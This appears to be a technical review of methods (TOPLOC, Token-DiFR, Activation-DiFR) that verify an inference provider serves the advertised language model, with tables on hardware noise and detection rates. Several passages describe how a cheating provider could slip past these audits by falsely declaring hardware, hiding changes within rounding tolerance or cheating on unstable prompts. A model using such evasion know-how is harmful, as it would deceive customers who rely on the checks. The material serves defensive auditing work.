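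The customer can choose the seed and send it with the request, which vLLM already allows as a standard setting, or both sides can derive the seed from a fixed rule. Jaghouar and colleagues used such a rule for a related purpose, stopping workers from picking easy prompts. They seeded prompt selection with the worker's address multiplied by the training step, plus the number of answers the worker had already submitted for that step. In Solberg's Sable, the verifier recomputes the seed and the sampling values itself.

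A rule that looks random isn't enough if the provider controls its inputs. Lim and Yong make this point about randomly choosing which parts of a computation to audit, and it also applies to sampling seeds. Public randomness, such as a beacon that publishes random numbers on a schedule, does not solve the problem by itself. A provider can still search for a favorable result by registering many candidates beforehand and picking one afterwards, or by choosing which past beacon value to use.

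The provider can be given the seed in advance, because knowing it doesn't reduce the computation needed to produce the correct answer. The provider should not know which answers the verifier will check.

Karvonen and colleagues emphasize that a fixed seed lets a verifier check any logged request later, even if nobody planned an audit when the request was made. The log must include the prompt, the answer, the seed and the sampling settings, and the verifier must know how the provider turns a seed into noise. Karvonen and colleagues recommend that providers of open models adopt a common sampling procedure, which typically takes only a few dozen lines of code.

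### Speculative decoding

A provider that writes with a small model could use the large model to correct the text. It would run the text through the large model, replace the first token that differs from the seeded choice, and continue from there. Repeating this until no differences remained would produce the large model's own answer. This is a form of speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes several tokens and the large target model checks them in one parallel pass. Providers use it legitimately to speed up generation, often by a factor of two to three. A dishonest provider could skip some corrections by keeping drafted tokens that lose to the seeded choice by a small margin, but each one would add to its mean score.

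The original version of speculative decoding instead keeps or rejects each proposal at random. For a proposed token x, with probability q(x) under the draft model and p(x) under the target model, the server draws a uniform random number u between 0 and 1 and keeps x if u·q(x) ≤ p(x). After a rejection, it draws a replacement from the tokens for which p − q is positive, with probabilities proportional to that difference. If the server keeps every proposal, it also samples one bonus token from the target model.

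Suppose the target model gives A and B probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the draft model gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The server keeps a proposed A two-thirds of the time, so A appears with probability 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6. It always keeps a proposed B, which contributes 0.1. In the remaining 30% of cases, it rejects a proposed A and replaces it with B, so B's total is 0.4 and both probabilities match the target model's exactly.

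An honest provider could still fail the ordinary Token-DiFR check. Its tokens come from the right distribution, but different random draws selected them, so its scores could resemble those of a provider with the wrong seed.

Karvonen and colleagues propose an extension in which the server records whether each token was an accepted proposal, a replacement for a rejected one, or a bonus token. The verifier needs this record because B in the example could be an accepted proposal or a replacement, and the two depend on different draws. Recording one of three possibilities takes less than two bits per token. The verifier runs both the draft and target models over the finished text and calculates how probable each token was, given its recorded type, the seed and the expected rounding noise. It therefore needs both models' weights and has to calibrate the noise of each.

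They did not test this extension to speculative decoding. They write that vLLM 0.10.0, which they used, did not yet support it, and that other variants would need their own rules and perhaps more metadata. Speculative decoding is common in production, so this gap in their evidence matters in practice.

Later work on faster decoding offers a simpler way to keep two machines' random draws matched. Zeng and Zanette (2026), in *Speculative Decoding Is Less Speculative Than You Think*, calculate each draw from the request's seed and the token's absolute position in the text. For Gumbel noise, they also use the token's number in the vocabulary. No draw depends on how many came before it, so extra proposals and rejections on one machine don't change its later draws.

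In their main method, the draft model proposes a tree of continuations. The target model then chooses its token at each position by Gumbel-max, using the seed's noise for that position. If the tree contains this token, the server moves on to the next position in the tree. Otherwise, it outputs the target's choice and starts a new round. Suppose the target model and the seed give "the cat sat down". A draft of "the cat slept" yields "the cat sat" in one round, while a draft of "the dog" yields only "the cat". In either case, the next round continues from the text produced so far, and the final text is the same.

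Zeng and Zanette prove that this always produces the same sequence as ordinary seeded sampling. The draft affects only how many tokens each round produces. They credit earlier research with the idea of an output that doesn't depend on the draft model, and their own aim was speed. The draft model can use the noise too, which helps it guess what the target will pick. This made decoding 4 to 25% faster than existing speculative methods in all 18 combinations of models and software that they tested.

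If a provider used this method, a verifier could apply Token-DiFR unchanged, without the draft model or any metadata. None of these papers tests the combination. The proof assumes identical logits, so a verifier would need to measure how much rounding noise the tree check adds. The result also doesn't cover Zeng and Zanette's second method, which prepares drafts in advance but accepts or rejects them by the original random rule. That method preserves only the output distribution, so a verifier would still need something like the extension that uses recorded token types.

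The same approach works for diffusion language models, which can fill in the positions of a text in an order other than left to right. *On the SPOT* (2026) uses a table of Gumbel noise with a row for each position, and keeps a drafted token only if the target model would choose it with the same noise. It proves that the draft doesn't change the distribution of the results. Verification would probably take more work than for left-to-right models, because each choice depends on which positions the model had already filled. A verifier would need to know the order in which the model filled them, and a single pass over the finished text would not reproduce the earlier, partly filled states.

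## How much do honest runs differ across GPUs, serving batches and software?

All the checks so far accept a provider whose results differ from the verifier's by no more than honest machines' results differ from each other, so the verifier has to know how large those honest differences are. *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels* (2026) distinguishes between an implementation whose results vary from run to run and two implementations that each repeat their results exactly but produce different results from each other. Repeating a run on one machine measures only that machine's own variation, so somebody has to run both an A100 and an H200 to learn how far their results differ.

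### TOPLOC's worst cases

Ong and colleagues generated 512-token answers to 400 prompts with three models. The provider and the verifier each used an A100, one RTX 4090 (a consumer card) or two 4090s with tensor parallelism. This table gives the largest number of exponent mismatches in any fingerprint, out of 128, against a limit of 38:

| Provider | Verifier on an A100 | Verifier on one 4090 | Verifier on two 4090s |
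|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 16 | 18 | 19 |
| One 4090 | 16 | 20 | 20 |
| Two 4090s | 15 | 15 | 15 |

In another test, they varied the attention kernel, the GPU program that mixes in information from earlier positions:

| Provider | Verifier with FlashAttention 2 | Verifier with PyTorch SDPA | Verifier with FlexAttention |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention 2 | 28 | 16 | 28 |
| PyTorch SDPA | 18 | 14 | 17 |
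| FlexAttention | 16 | 16 | 12 |

The worst case was 28, against a limit of 38. Mantissa differences also stayed within their limits, with a worst mean of 6.3 steps (limit 10) and a worst median of 4 (limit 8). But the limits were based partly on these results, so the margins don't show whether honest runs on new machines would also stay within them.

Changing the GPU made little difference. Two A100s reached 16 mismatches, about as many as pairs of different GPUs, and one of the two pairs that reached 28 used FlashAttention 2 on both sides. Much of the worst-case noise probably comes from the difference between replay and step-by-step generation. Each entry gives the mismatches for only the worst fingerprint among thousands, so a gap of a few mismatches between two entries is weak evidence of a real difference.

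The verifier's precision matters too, because a tight limit can reject honest answers when the verifier recomputes them more precisely than the provider did. A bf16 verifier accepted every answer computed in 32-bit arithmetic, with at most 14 exponent mismatches. A 32-bit verifier, which has its own limits, rejected every answer computed in bf16. The mean mantissa difference was at least 27,892 of the finer 32-bit steps, against a limit of 256. One bf16 step equals 65,536 of those steps, so storing the values in bf16 can by itself cause an error of this size.

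### Two stable models and an unstable one

Karvonen and colleagues measured Token-DiFR scores, which measure the gap between the verifier's seeded choice and the provider's token, for five honest setups. The verifier always ran vLLM on one H200. In four setups, the provider ran vLLM on one H200, four H200s, one A100 or four A100s. In the fifth, it ran Hugging Face's software on an H200, with vLLM's sampling procedure copied so that only the model's computation could differ.

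Scores for the two 8B models barely changed across honest setups, and their mean was 0.00 in every one. For Llama 3.1 8B, the 99.9th percentile ranged from 0.12 to 0.15 in honest setups, while FP8 weights raised it to 1.03. For Qwen3-8B, it ranged from 0.21 to 0.23, and FP8 weights raised it to 1.24.

The mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B behaved very differently:

| Provider's setup | Mean score | 99.9th percentile | Tokens that the verifier's filter discards |
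|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, one H200 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01% |
| Honest, four H200s | 0.00 | 0.72 | 0.11% |
| Honest, four A100s | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.12% |
| Honest, one A100 | 0.02 | 4.02 | 0.11% |
| Honest, Hugging Face on an H200 | 0.06 | 5.24 | 0.24% |
| FP8 weights on an H200 | 0.01 | 1.58 | 0.27% |
| FP8 KV cache on an H200 | 0.02 | 1.80 | 0.40% |
| 4-bit weights on an H200 | 0.05 | 3.07 | 1.14% |

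The honest provider with one A100 has a higher mean than a provider that serves FP8 weights, and the honest Hugging Face run has a higher mean than a run with 4-bit weights. But when the provider and the verifier both use one H200, this model has less noise than either 8B model.

GPU type alone can't explain the A100 result, since four A100s scored almost the same as four H200s. The software may have selected an unusual kernel for the single A100. Karvonen and colleagues leave open whether the mixture-of-experts design or the current software is responsible.

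The Hugging Face run may differ from the reference run in more than rounding. It contains about 808,000 tokens, 29% more than the reference run, while for the 8B models the two totals agree to within 0.4%. Either this run covered more prompts or its answers were longer, and rounding alone is unlikely to make answers that much longer on average.

Software versions can also change results. Cankaya found that a major update of the kernel libraries changed hidden states by 1 to 5%, while a minor one changed nothing. For comparison, TOPLOC's limit on the mean mantissa difference allows the largest values to change by 4 to 8%. Cankaya ranks the number format as the largest source of differences, followed by the attention implementation, the GPU model, and then a group that includes batch size and tensor parallelism. This ranking is rough, and Qwen3-30B-A3B is an exception, since moving to one A100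 changed its scores more than switching to FP8 weights did.

### What this does to the threshold

Suppose a verifier averages the scores of 10,000 tokens from Qwen3-30B-A3B. The honest A100 has a mean score of 0.02 and a standard deviation per token of 0.25, while FP8 weights on an H200 have a mean of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.11. If tokens were independent, the standard deviations of the averages would be only about 0.0025 and 0.0011, so a threshold between the two means would flag nearly every honest A100 sample and accept nearly every FP8 sample. Collecting more tokens would not help, because averaging reduces random variation but not a consistent difference between two setups.

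To accept honest runs on the A100, the verifier has to raise the threshold above 0.02, but it then also accepts FP8 weights. Pooling the four vLLM setups has this effect and also spreads false alarms unevenly. If each setup supplies a quarter of the pool and only A100 runs come near the threshold, an overall false positive rate of 1% means 4% for honest A100 providers and almost zero for the others.

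Karvonen and colleagues left the Hugging Face runs out of their default baseline for this model because they considered noise comparable to that of an FP8 KV cache too large to accept as honest. They added that users must decide which differences between implementations to tolerate. Excluding the runs is reasonable if the contract names the serving software, but otherwise the verifier would flag an honest provider for using a different program. They also applied the rule inconsistently, since they kept the single A100 in the pool even though it has the same mean score as the FP8 KV cache and a much higher 99.9th percentile.

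The means in the table make the Hugging Face run look worse than 4-bit weights because they leave out tokens that the verifier's top-k or top-p filter discards. The actual test gives each of those tokens the maximum score. With a maximum of 4, for example, the mean rises to about 0.10 for 4-bit weights and 0.07 for the Hugging Face run, but only to about 0.04 for the FP8 KV cache. This would explain why Karvonen and colleagues could still detect 4-bit weights after adding the Hugging Face runs to the baseline, but had difficulty detecting an FP8 KV cache. By the same calculation, the means for the honest A100 run and FP8 weights are both about 0.02.

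### What mismatched hardware costs in bytes

Fingerprints of hidden states have the same problem, but the provider can partly make up for it by sending more data. Karvonen and colleagues calculated how many bytes per token a verifier needs to detect an FP8 KV cache within 32 tokens. They varied how many numbers the provider recorded per token and on how many tokens, and counted one byte for each number. The columns give the target AUC at 1% FPR:

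| Model and hardware | Method | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, H200 to H200 | Activation-DiFR | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| | TOPLOC | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, H200 to H200 | Activation-DiFR | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| | TOPLOC | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, A100 to H200 | Activation-DiFR | 1.44 | 2 | 7.25 | 30 |
| | TOPLOC | 7.25 | 14.5 | 32 | 54 |

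When the honest provider uses an A100 instead of an H200, reaching an AUC of 0.999 takes 26 times as much data with Activation-DiFR and 57 times as much with TOPLOC. For a 2,000-token answer, the data grows from about 560 bytes to 14.5 kilobytes with Activation-DiFR and from 1.1 to 64 kilobytes with TOPLOC. These files are still small. The bigger problem is that the verifier must plan for the worst hardware pair before the provider starts recording.

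The comparison is probably harder for the verifier than many real cases. Karvonen and colleagues ran all their misconfigured providers on H200s, the verifier's own hardware, so hardware differences added a lot of noise to the honest provider's results but none to the cheater's. A provider that compressed its cache on an A100 would have errors from both the compression and the hardware. Cankaya found that differences from separate causes roughly add up, so such a provider should be easier to distinguish from honest providers on A100s. The verifier would benefit only if it had calibrated on A100s and knew that the provider used them.

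### The serving batch

Neither *TOPLOC* nor *DiFR* reports a controlled experiment that varies the serving batch. The "batch size" in Karvonen and colleagues' tables is the evidence size, not the serving batch. The honest runs in both papers probably include some noise from serving batches, because vLLM groups requests automatically, but the results don't show how much, or whether honest runs on a busier server would exceed the limits.

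Cankaya kept one request fixed and varied the number of requests batched with it, feeding in the same tokens at every step so that the text could not diverge. Adding requests generally changed the results. When the model processed a finished text in one pass, the differences disappeared for sequences above about 4,000 tokens, where the software seems to use the same kernels at every batch size. In token-by-token generation, some neighboring batch sizes, such as 4 and 5, gave identical results, but these matches became rarer as the text grew longer.

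For long answers, the verifier can replay several at once without adding noise, but the provider's rounding still depends on how busy its server was. Cankaya suggests that the provider log the batch size, one whole number for each pass through the model. The verifier could then reproduce the rounding that depends on batch size instead of allowing for it.

In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) batched test questions with 1, 3, 7 or 15 other random questions and ran each combination 50 times. They used three NVIDIA GPUs (A100, A6000 and H200) and Huawei's Ascend 910, with four models of 8 to 12 billion weights. They compared token probabilities only up to the point where the texts diverged. About 90% of the top-ten probabilities varied by less than 0.01% across the runs, and about 1% varied by as much as 5%. The variation grew with batch size on every model and GPU.

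Fu and colleagues measured the variation within each of the four chips separately and found it almost the same size on all of them, which doesn't show that the chips agree with one another. The raw logits varied by similar amounts everywhere, but the probabilities changed noticeably only when they were between about 0.1 and 0.9, where several tokens compete. Text with many uncertain choices should therefore produce more token flips on honest machines than predictable text, and a verifier that calibrates on ordinary chat could underestimate the noise on less predictable text.

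In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four models of 7 or 8 billion weights on every combination of two GPU types (L40S and A100), two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. In a closer look at one of the models, the probability of the top token varied more with smaller batches. This seems to be the opposite of what Fu and colleagues found, but the two groups measured different things. Yuan and colleagues compared runs on two and four GPUs at a given batch size, while Fu and colleagues compared repeated runs on one GPU with different neighbors. A large batch could easily make one measure rise and the other fall.

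All these models are dense, meaning that every token passes through all the weights, so the effect of the serving batch on mixture-of-experts models is much less certain. Yet Qwen3-30B-A3B, the model with the largest differences between honest setups, is a mixture-of-experts model.

A provider can remove the effect of the serving batch by using batch-invariant kernels. According to *LLM-42* (2026), the serving engines vLLM and SGLang have both adopted such kernels, though their results still differ between GPU designs. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) describes kernels that give identical bits across GPU designs as well, because they restrict all arithmetic to the fused multiply-add, a standardized operation that every GPU rounds in the same way. If providers used these kernels, neither the GPU type nor the serving batch would cause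 honest runs to differ in the operations the kernels cover.

### Choosing the baseline

A verifier that knows the provider's exact setup can calibrate on that setup alone. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, this restored good detection of every change that Karvonen and colleagues tried, including a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0. When they calibrated on all four vLLM setups together, they could no longer reliably detect the temperature change. After they added the Hugging Face runs, an FP8 KV cache also became hard to distinguish from the noise in honest runs. Wrong seeds and 4-bit weights remained easy to detect. Ong and colleagues had already suspected that TOPLOC might reliably distinguish FP8 from bf16 only when the devices and attention kernels match.

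If a verifier calibrates on the setup a provider declares, the provider has an incentive to lie about it. It could serve FP8 weights on an H200 and claim to use a single A100, whose honest scores are higher. Karvonen and colleagues flag only high scores, which protects a provider whose setup happens to match the verifier's. When the provider has declared its hardware, a verifier could also flag scores that are too low, or compare the whole distribution. In this example, the 99.9th percentile would be 1.58 instead of the 4.02 expected from an A100. Cankaya treats exact rounding errors as a signature of the provider's hardware and software, which could expose a false declaration.

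Pooling requires the verifier to run every setup it considers acceptable, and it can make a detector look better than it is. Activation-DiFR checks only the model's computation, so it should not be able to detect a wrong sampling seed. Yet Karvonen and colleagues report an AUC of about 0.85 for detecting one on Qwen3-30B-A3B. They warn that classifiers can pick up the hardware difference between a misconfigured run on a single GPU and an honest pool from mixed hardware, which probably happened here. The AUC at 1% FPR, a stricter measure, was only 0.51, so it was largely unaffected.

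Karvonen and colleagues suggest a simpler method that uses a deliberate perturbation to set the threshold. The verifier runs one reference setup with an FP8 KV cache and accepts any provider that scores no worse, so it doesn't have to own every kind of GPU. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, this would accept FP8 weights and flag 4-bit weights, with the honest A100 near the limit. For the 8B models, it would be much less strict than a pooled baseline. Their honest scores are far below those of an FP8 KV cache, so a pooled baseline could catch a provider that compresses its cache, which this method accepts by design.

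Their other suggested yardstick, a temperature of 1.1, may be too strict for the larger model. Excluding tokens the filter discards, its 99.9th percentile is 0.21, compared with 0.72 for an honest provider that splits the model across four H200s. A verifier using this yardstick might flag a provider just for using tensor parallelism. Before adopting any perturbation, a verifier should test it against at least a few honest setups of the model being checked.

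### Room for deliberate errors

A cheater can exploit the tolerance that honest providers need, whatever the baseline. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, found that errors from honest recomputation in bf16 can be large enough to hide deliberate changes to a model's internal values, while 32-bit arithmetic left a clear margin between the two.

Yuan and colleagues report that serving in 32-bit arithmetic takes twice the memory and twice the inference time of bf16. In their tests with one reasoning model on the MATH500 benchmark, the 12 setups gave different texts for over 90% of the problems in bf16 but for only 2.2% in 32-bit arithmetic. They also propose storing weights in 16 bits and converting them to 32 bits just before each multiplication. This needs 34% less memory than full 32-bit inference, and the texts diverged in fewer than 3.4% of cases. A verifier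 can't get this consistency by raising precision only on its own side, because the provider's rounding errors are already in the answer.

### Customers who look for unstable prompts

The tolerance can also be too small, so that an honest provider fails the check. This is the risk behind Ong and colleagues' warning about unstable prompts. A customer who wants a refund, or a competitor who wants the provider penalized, might submit such prompts deliberately.

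An attacker could exploit cancellation, which can leave exactly zero on one machine and a small nonzero number on another. Ong and colleagues compared all 4,096 values of the hidden state at the 2,048th token of 2,000 answers from Llama 3.1 8B. In 0.2% of the 8.2 million comparisons, the exponents differed by 100 or more, which they attribute to cancellation. Only one of these differences was among the 128 largest values, so they would hardly affect TOPLOC's checks in normal use. A prompt that caused many cancellations early in the computation could be more damaging. The errors would enter the KV cache and affect every later token, and in a long answer they might eventually reach the largest values.

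Ong and colleagues did not try to build such a prompt, so nobody knows how hard it would be to find one. For the separate problem of detecting FP8, they suggest that the verifier could predict from its own computation how unstable an answer will be and adjust the limits, which might help here too. A verifier could also replay only the failed answers on a second trusted setup, and not count a failure against the provider if the two trusted setups disagreed by more than the limit. But a provider that could recognize unstable prompts could then cheat on them without penalty.

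## Which substitutions are caught, and on how much evidence?

The smaller the change, the more tokens a verifier needs to distinguish it from an honest provider's noise. A different model fails TOPLOC's check within one 32-token fingerprint, while Token-DiFR needs about 10,000 tokens to detect an FP8 KV cache reliably. The table lists changes roughly from largest to smallest. The TOPLOC rows come from Ong and colleagues and use that method's fixed limits. The other rows come from Karvonen and colleagues' tests on Qwen3-30B-A3B, the noisiest of their three models, and pool the four vLLM setups as the honest baseline.

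| Change | Method | Tokens | Error rate or AUC at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different model | TOPLOC | 32 | No errors |
| Added system prompt | TOPLOC | 32 | No errors |
| bf16 sold as 32-bit | TOPLOC | 32 | No errors |
| Wrong sampling seed | Token-DiFR | 100 | 0.998 |
| 4-bit weights | Token-DiFR | 1,000 | 1.000 |
| | Activation-DiFR | 4 | 1.000 |
| FP8 KV cache | Token-DiFR | 10,000 | 1.000 |
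| | Activation-DiFR | 16 | 0.998 |
| Sampling bug in 1% of tokens | Token-DiFR, extreme scores only | 10,000 | 1.000 |
| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | Token-DiFR | 10,000 | 0.498 (nothing caught) |
| | Cross-entropy | Up to 10,000 | Detected reliably |
| Light fine-tune or small prompt edit | All of the above | – | Not tested |

### Different models, prompts and number formats

Ong and colleagues generated answers with Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and INTELLECT-1, then replayed each answer with the other models and with Gemma 2 9B. At least 125 of the 128 exponents differed in every fingerprint, well above TOPLOC's limit of 38. When the same model generated and replayed the answer, at most 19 differed. The mismatches are so frequent because two different models had at most six of their 128 largest values in the same positions, and the provider's polynomial returns an unrelated number at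 any position they don't share. INTELLECT-1 and Llama 3.1 8B have similar architectures but different weights, and their exponents still differed this much, so a shared design does not help a substitute pass.

They also added three hidden system prompts, which the verifier left out of its replay. One told the model to advertise a vitamin supplement, one to avoid talking about homelessness and poverty, and one to praise tacos. The lowest exponent mismatch counts were 95, 74 and 67 respectively, while the highest count in any honest run was 28. The taco prompt was very short, so even a few extra words can change the hidden states far more than any honest run did.

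Comparing mantissas is the only reliable way to catch a provider that advertises 32-bit arithmetic but uses bf16, because some of the bf16 fingerprints had no exponent mismatches. But this test provides little evidence about the usual commercial case, because most providers advertise bf16 and would save money by dropping to 8 or 4 bits.

### How detection improves with more tokens

For Qwen3-30B-A3B, Karvonen and colleagues report Token-DiFR's AUC at 1% FPR for samples of up to 10,000 tokens:

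| Tokens | Wrong seed | 4-bit weights | FP8 KV cache | Temperature 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.674 | 0.547 | 0.511 | 0.500 |
| 30 | 0.867 | 0.607 | 0.518 | 0.500 |
| 100 | 0.998 | 0.792 | 0.537 | 0.499 |
| 300 | 1.000 | 0.977 | 0.587 | 0.498 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.718 | 0.498 |
| 3,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.930 | 0.498 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.498 |

Doubling one of these stricter scores and subtracting 1 gives roughly the share of cheating samples caught, averaged over thresholds with at most 1% false positives. For 4-bit weights, the ordinary AUC at 300 tokens is 0.9993, which supports the paper's main claim that 300 tokens are enough. The stricter score is 0.977, so the check misses about 5% of cheating samples. At 100 tokens, the check misses about 40%, even though the ordinary AUC is 0.978.

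Token-DiFR needs so many tokens because most of them match even when the provider has changed the model or its cache. The 4-bit copy matched the verifier's choice at 93% of positions and the FP8 cache at 96%. Honest providers whose setup differed from the verifier's matched at 97 or 98%. In 300 tokens, that is about 21 mismatches for 4-bit weights, 12 for the FP8 cache and 6 to 9 for these honest providers. The sizes of the gaps help separate them, but a difference of a few mismatches can easily be chance.

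Activation-DiFR, which also gets evidence from tokens that match, needs far fewer tokens. For 4-bit weights, its AUC at 1% FPR was 0.666 with one token, 0.985 with two and 1.000 with four. For an FP8 cache, it rose from 0.700 with four tokens to 0.929 with eight and 0.998 with 16.

The two 8B models are less noisy. For these models, Token-DiFR needed 100 to 500 tokens to detect 4-bit weights or a wrong seed, and 1,000 to 5,000 to detect an FP8 cache. Activation-DiFR needed about four tokens to detect an FP8 cache in Llama 3.1 8B, using eight numbers per fingerprint.

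These token counts apply to a provider that cheats uniformly. Karvonen and colleagues drew the tokens in each sample at random from answers to 2,000 prompts, so a 300-token sample contains very few tokens from any one answer. Tokens from a single 300-token answer share a context and a cache, and their errors probably cluster. A verifier judging one answer may therefore need more tokens than the table shows.

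The scores of 1.000 at 10,000 tokens also come from little independent data. Half of each run's roughly 600,000 tokens went into the test set, enough for about 30 separate 10,000-token samples per setup, or about 125 for the honest pool. Even if none of 125 independent honest samples raised a false alarm, the true false positive rate could be as high as 2.4%.

Neither table includes FP8 weights, although they are a likely way for a provider to save money. Karvonen and colleagues write that Token-DiFR detects 8-bit quantization within a few thousand tokens, but their detailed detection results cover only the FP8 cache. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, FP8 weights scored slightly lower than the FP8 cache, so detecting them would probably take more tokens.

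### Why Token-DiFR misses a small change in temperature

Suppose the provider samples at temperature 1.1 and the verifier checks at 1.0. Both use the same logits ℓ and the same noise g. Let t* be the provider's token and t̂ the verifier's. The provider chose t* because

ℓ[t*] + 1.1·g[t*] ≥ ℓ[t̂] + 1.1·g[t̂].

Rearranging this gives a limit on the Token-DiFR score, provided that both tokens pass the filters:

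δ ≤ 0.1·(g[t*] − g[t̂]).

If the noise for the two tokens differs by 3, the score is at most 0.3. The measured 99.9th percentile, 0.21, is consistent with this bound and far below the honest A100's. The temperature change also produced fewer token mismatches than moving to other hardware did, with 99% of tokens matching.

As the sample grew to 10,000 tokens, the ordinary AUC rose to 0.77, but the AUC at 1% FPR fell to 0.4975, its lowest possible value. The check therefore caught nothing at any threshold within the 1% FPR limit. The mix of honest setups probably explains this. If the temperature run scores above three of the four setups but below the single A100, it scores higher in about three quarters of the comparisons, but any threshold that accepts the A100 also accepts the temperature run.

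Cross-entropy detects a higher temperature because the provider then chooses unlikely tokens more often. The mean rose from 0.27 to 0.29 for Qwen3-30B-A3B and from about 0.50 to 0.62 for Llama 3.1 8B. Changing the hardware in an honest setup hardly affects this score. The mean for Qwen3-30B-A3B was 0.27 in every honest setup, even with Hugging Face's software. With a standard deviation of about 0.6 per token, the average of 10,000 independent tokens has a standard error of 0.006, so a rise of 0.02 is detectable at about three standard errors.

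This comparison requires the verifier to know each token's probability under the reference model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports that an audit using only the visible text could not distinguish neighboring temperatures. The paper describes this as desirable, because the audit should not flag an honest provider for adjusting the temperature.

### Why Activation-DiFR appears to detect a wrong seed

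Activation-DiFR can't check seeds, so its AUC of 0.85 to 0.87 for a wrong seed probably comes from hardware differences in the honest pool. A temperature of 1.1, which also leaves the hidden states correct, gave almost the same results. Karvonen and colleagues describe this effect in an appendix, using cross-entropy as their example, and their explanation also fits here.

A simple calculation reproduces the numbers. The wrong-seed provider used one H200, just like the verifier and one of the four honest setups. Its hidden states should therefore be closer to the verifier's than those of the other three setups. A classifier that treats close agreement as suspicious would rank the wrong-seed sample correctly against three quarters of the pool and guess against the rest:

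0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875.

The same classifier would be almost useless at a low false positive rate (FPR). To flag 4% of wrong-seed samples, it would also have to flag 4% of the honest samples from the single H200, and those flagged samples make up 1% of the honest pool. Its AUC at 1% FPR would therefore be 0.5075, which equals the reported value for one token.

This explanation conflicts with the paper's stated method, which assigns a score of 0.5 whenever a misconfigured run agrees with the reference more closely than the honest pool does. Perhaps the researchers did not apply that rule to these results. A change that a method cannot, in principle, detect is still a useful control, because any apparent success in detecting it must come from the test setup.

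### Rare bugs need a score that emphasizes extremes

Karvonen and colleagues simulated a faulty sampler that worked normally for 99% of tokens. For the other 1%, it ignored the logits and picked one of the top k candidates at random, with k equal to 2 or 32.

With k = 2, about half of the random picks are the leading token, which leaves roughly 50 doubtful choices in 10,000 tokens. The default Token-DiFR score averages them with all the others and caps each one, which makes them hard to find in Qwen3-30B-A3B. The verifier's filter discards about 31 of the faulty sampler's 10,000 tokens. If the cap is 2, these add

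31 × 2 / 10,000 = 0.006

to the mean. An honest provider on one A100 already averages about 0.02 before capping, because it has many moderate gaps. The average is therefore higher for honest hardware than for the bug.

Counting only extreme scores reverses this. The filter discards at most 12 of every 10,000 tokens from an honest vLLM setup, including on the A100. Karvonen and colleagues set every score below the 99.99th percentile to zero and capped the rest at the 99.999th. With this rule, the AUC at 1% FPR for the k = 2 bug reached 1.0 at 10,000 tokens.

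With k = 32, the sampler often picks a token that the verifier would have excluded, and the filter discards 94 tokens in 10,000. Even so, cross-entropy detected this bug in Qwen3-30B-A3B better than the average Token-DiFR score did. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average Token-DiFR score detected both bugs from modest samples.

Another option is to convert each gap into a likelihood, assuming the rounding noise is normally distributed. For large gaps, this score grows with the square of the gap, so a gap of 4 counts about 16 times as much as a gap of 1. Karvonen and colleagues found that this gave modest gains at best, mostly in detecting bugs.

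One recommendation is to run several scores in parallel, since they can all use the same replay. The verifier must then set each threshold to flag fewer honest samples, because five scores with a 1% false positive rate each could together flag up to 5% of them.

### What FP8 reveals about fixed limits

Ong and colleagues could distinguish FP8 from bf16 in preliminary experiments, but the margin was small, and they did not test KV cache compression. Karvonen and colleagues applied trained classifiers to the same kind of fingerprint and detected an FP8 KV cache in Llama 3.1 8B almost perfectly from 32 tokens.

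One weakness of TOPLOC's decision rule is that it uses the same limits for models with different amounts of noise. When the same model generated and checked the answers, the largest number of exponent mismatches was 8 for INTELLECT-1, 13 for Llama 3.1 8B, 17 for Llama 3.1 70B and 19 for Gemma 2 9B. The limit of 38 mismatches therefore leaves much more room for cheating with INTELLECT-1 than with Gemma.

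Second, it judges each fingerprint separately. Honest fingerprints from Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.65 exponent mismatches. If a quantized copy averaged 6 and never exceeded 38, every fingerprint would pass, even though the average over ten of them would make the difference obvious.

Each classifier takes only one number, the average score of a sample, and learns where to separate honest from misconfigured runs. The improvement therefore comes from calibrating on the right model and combining evidence, and a verifier could do both without a complicated detector. However, each model needs a new calibration. A threshold and cap chosen to detect an FP8 cache may also work badly against another change, as happened with the sampling bug. Fixed limits remain adequate for detecting a different model, where the mismatches rise from 19 to 125.

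### Light fine-tunes

A fine-tuned copy starts from the advertised weights, so its largest hidden values probably stay in mostly the same positions. Ong and colleagues say that slight fine-tuning and minor prompt edits are much harder to detect than the changes they tested. Karvonen and colleagues didn't test a fine-tuned model. The guarantee in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* applies only to models whose behavior differs substantially from the advertised model's. A fine-tune usually saves no computation, but it could add a commercial bias or a backdoor.

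Research on monitoring services over time provides indirect evidence. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues made 58 altered versions of each of five models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights. They sent the prompt "x", requested one token, and compared the average log-probabilities from ten responses before and after the change. This was enough to detect one step of ordinary fine-tuning on a single example. Across all the changes, the AUC was 0.915.

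LoRA fine-tuning, which trains small additional matrices instead of all the weights, was hard to detect with every method they tried. They attribute this to the size of the update. These are the distances between the original and fine-tuned weights of Qwen2.5-0.5B:

| Training steps | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000000043 | 0.000013 |
| 16 | 0.000000095 | 0.00013 |
| 256 | 0.000014 | 0.0035 |

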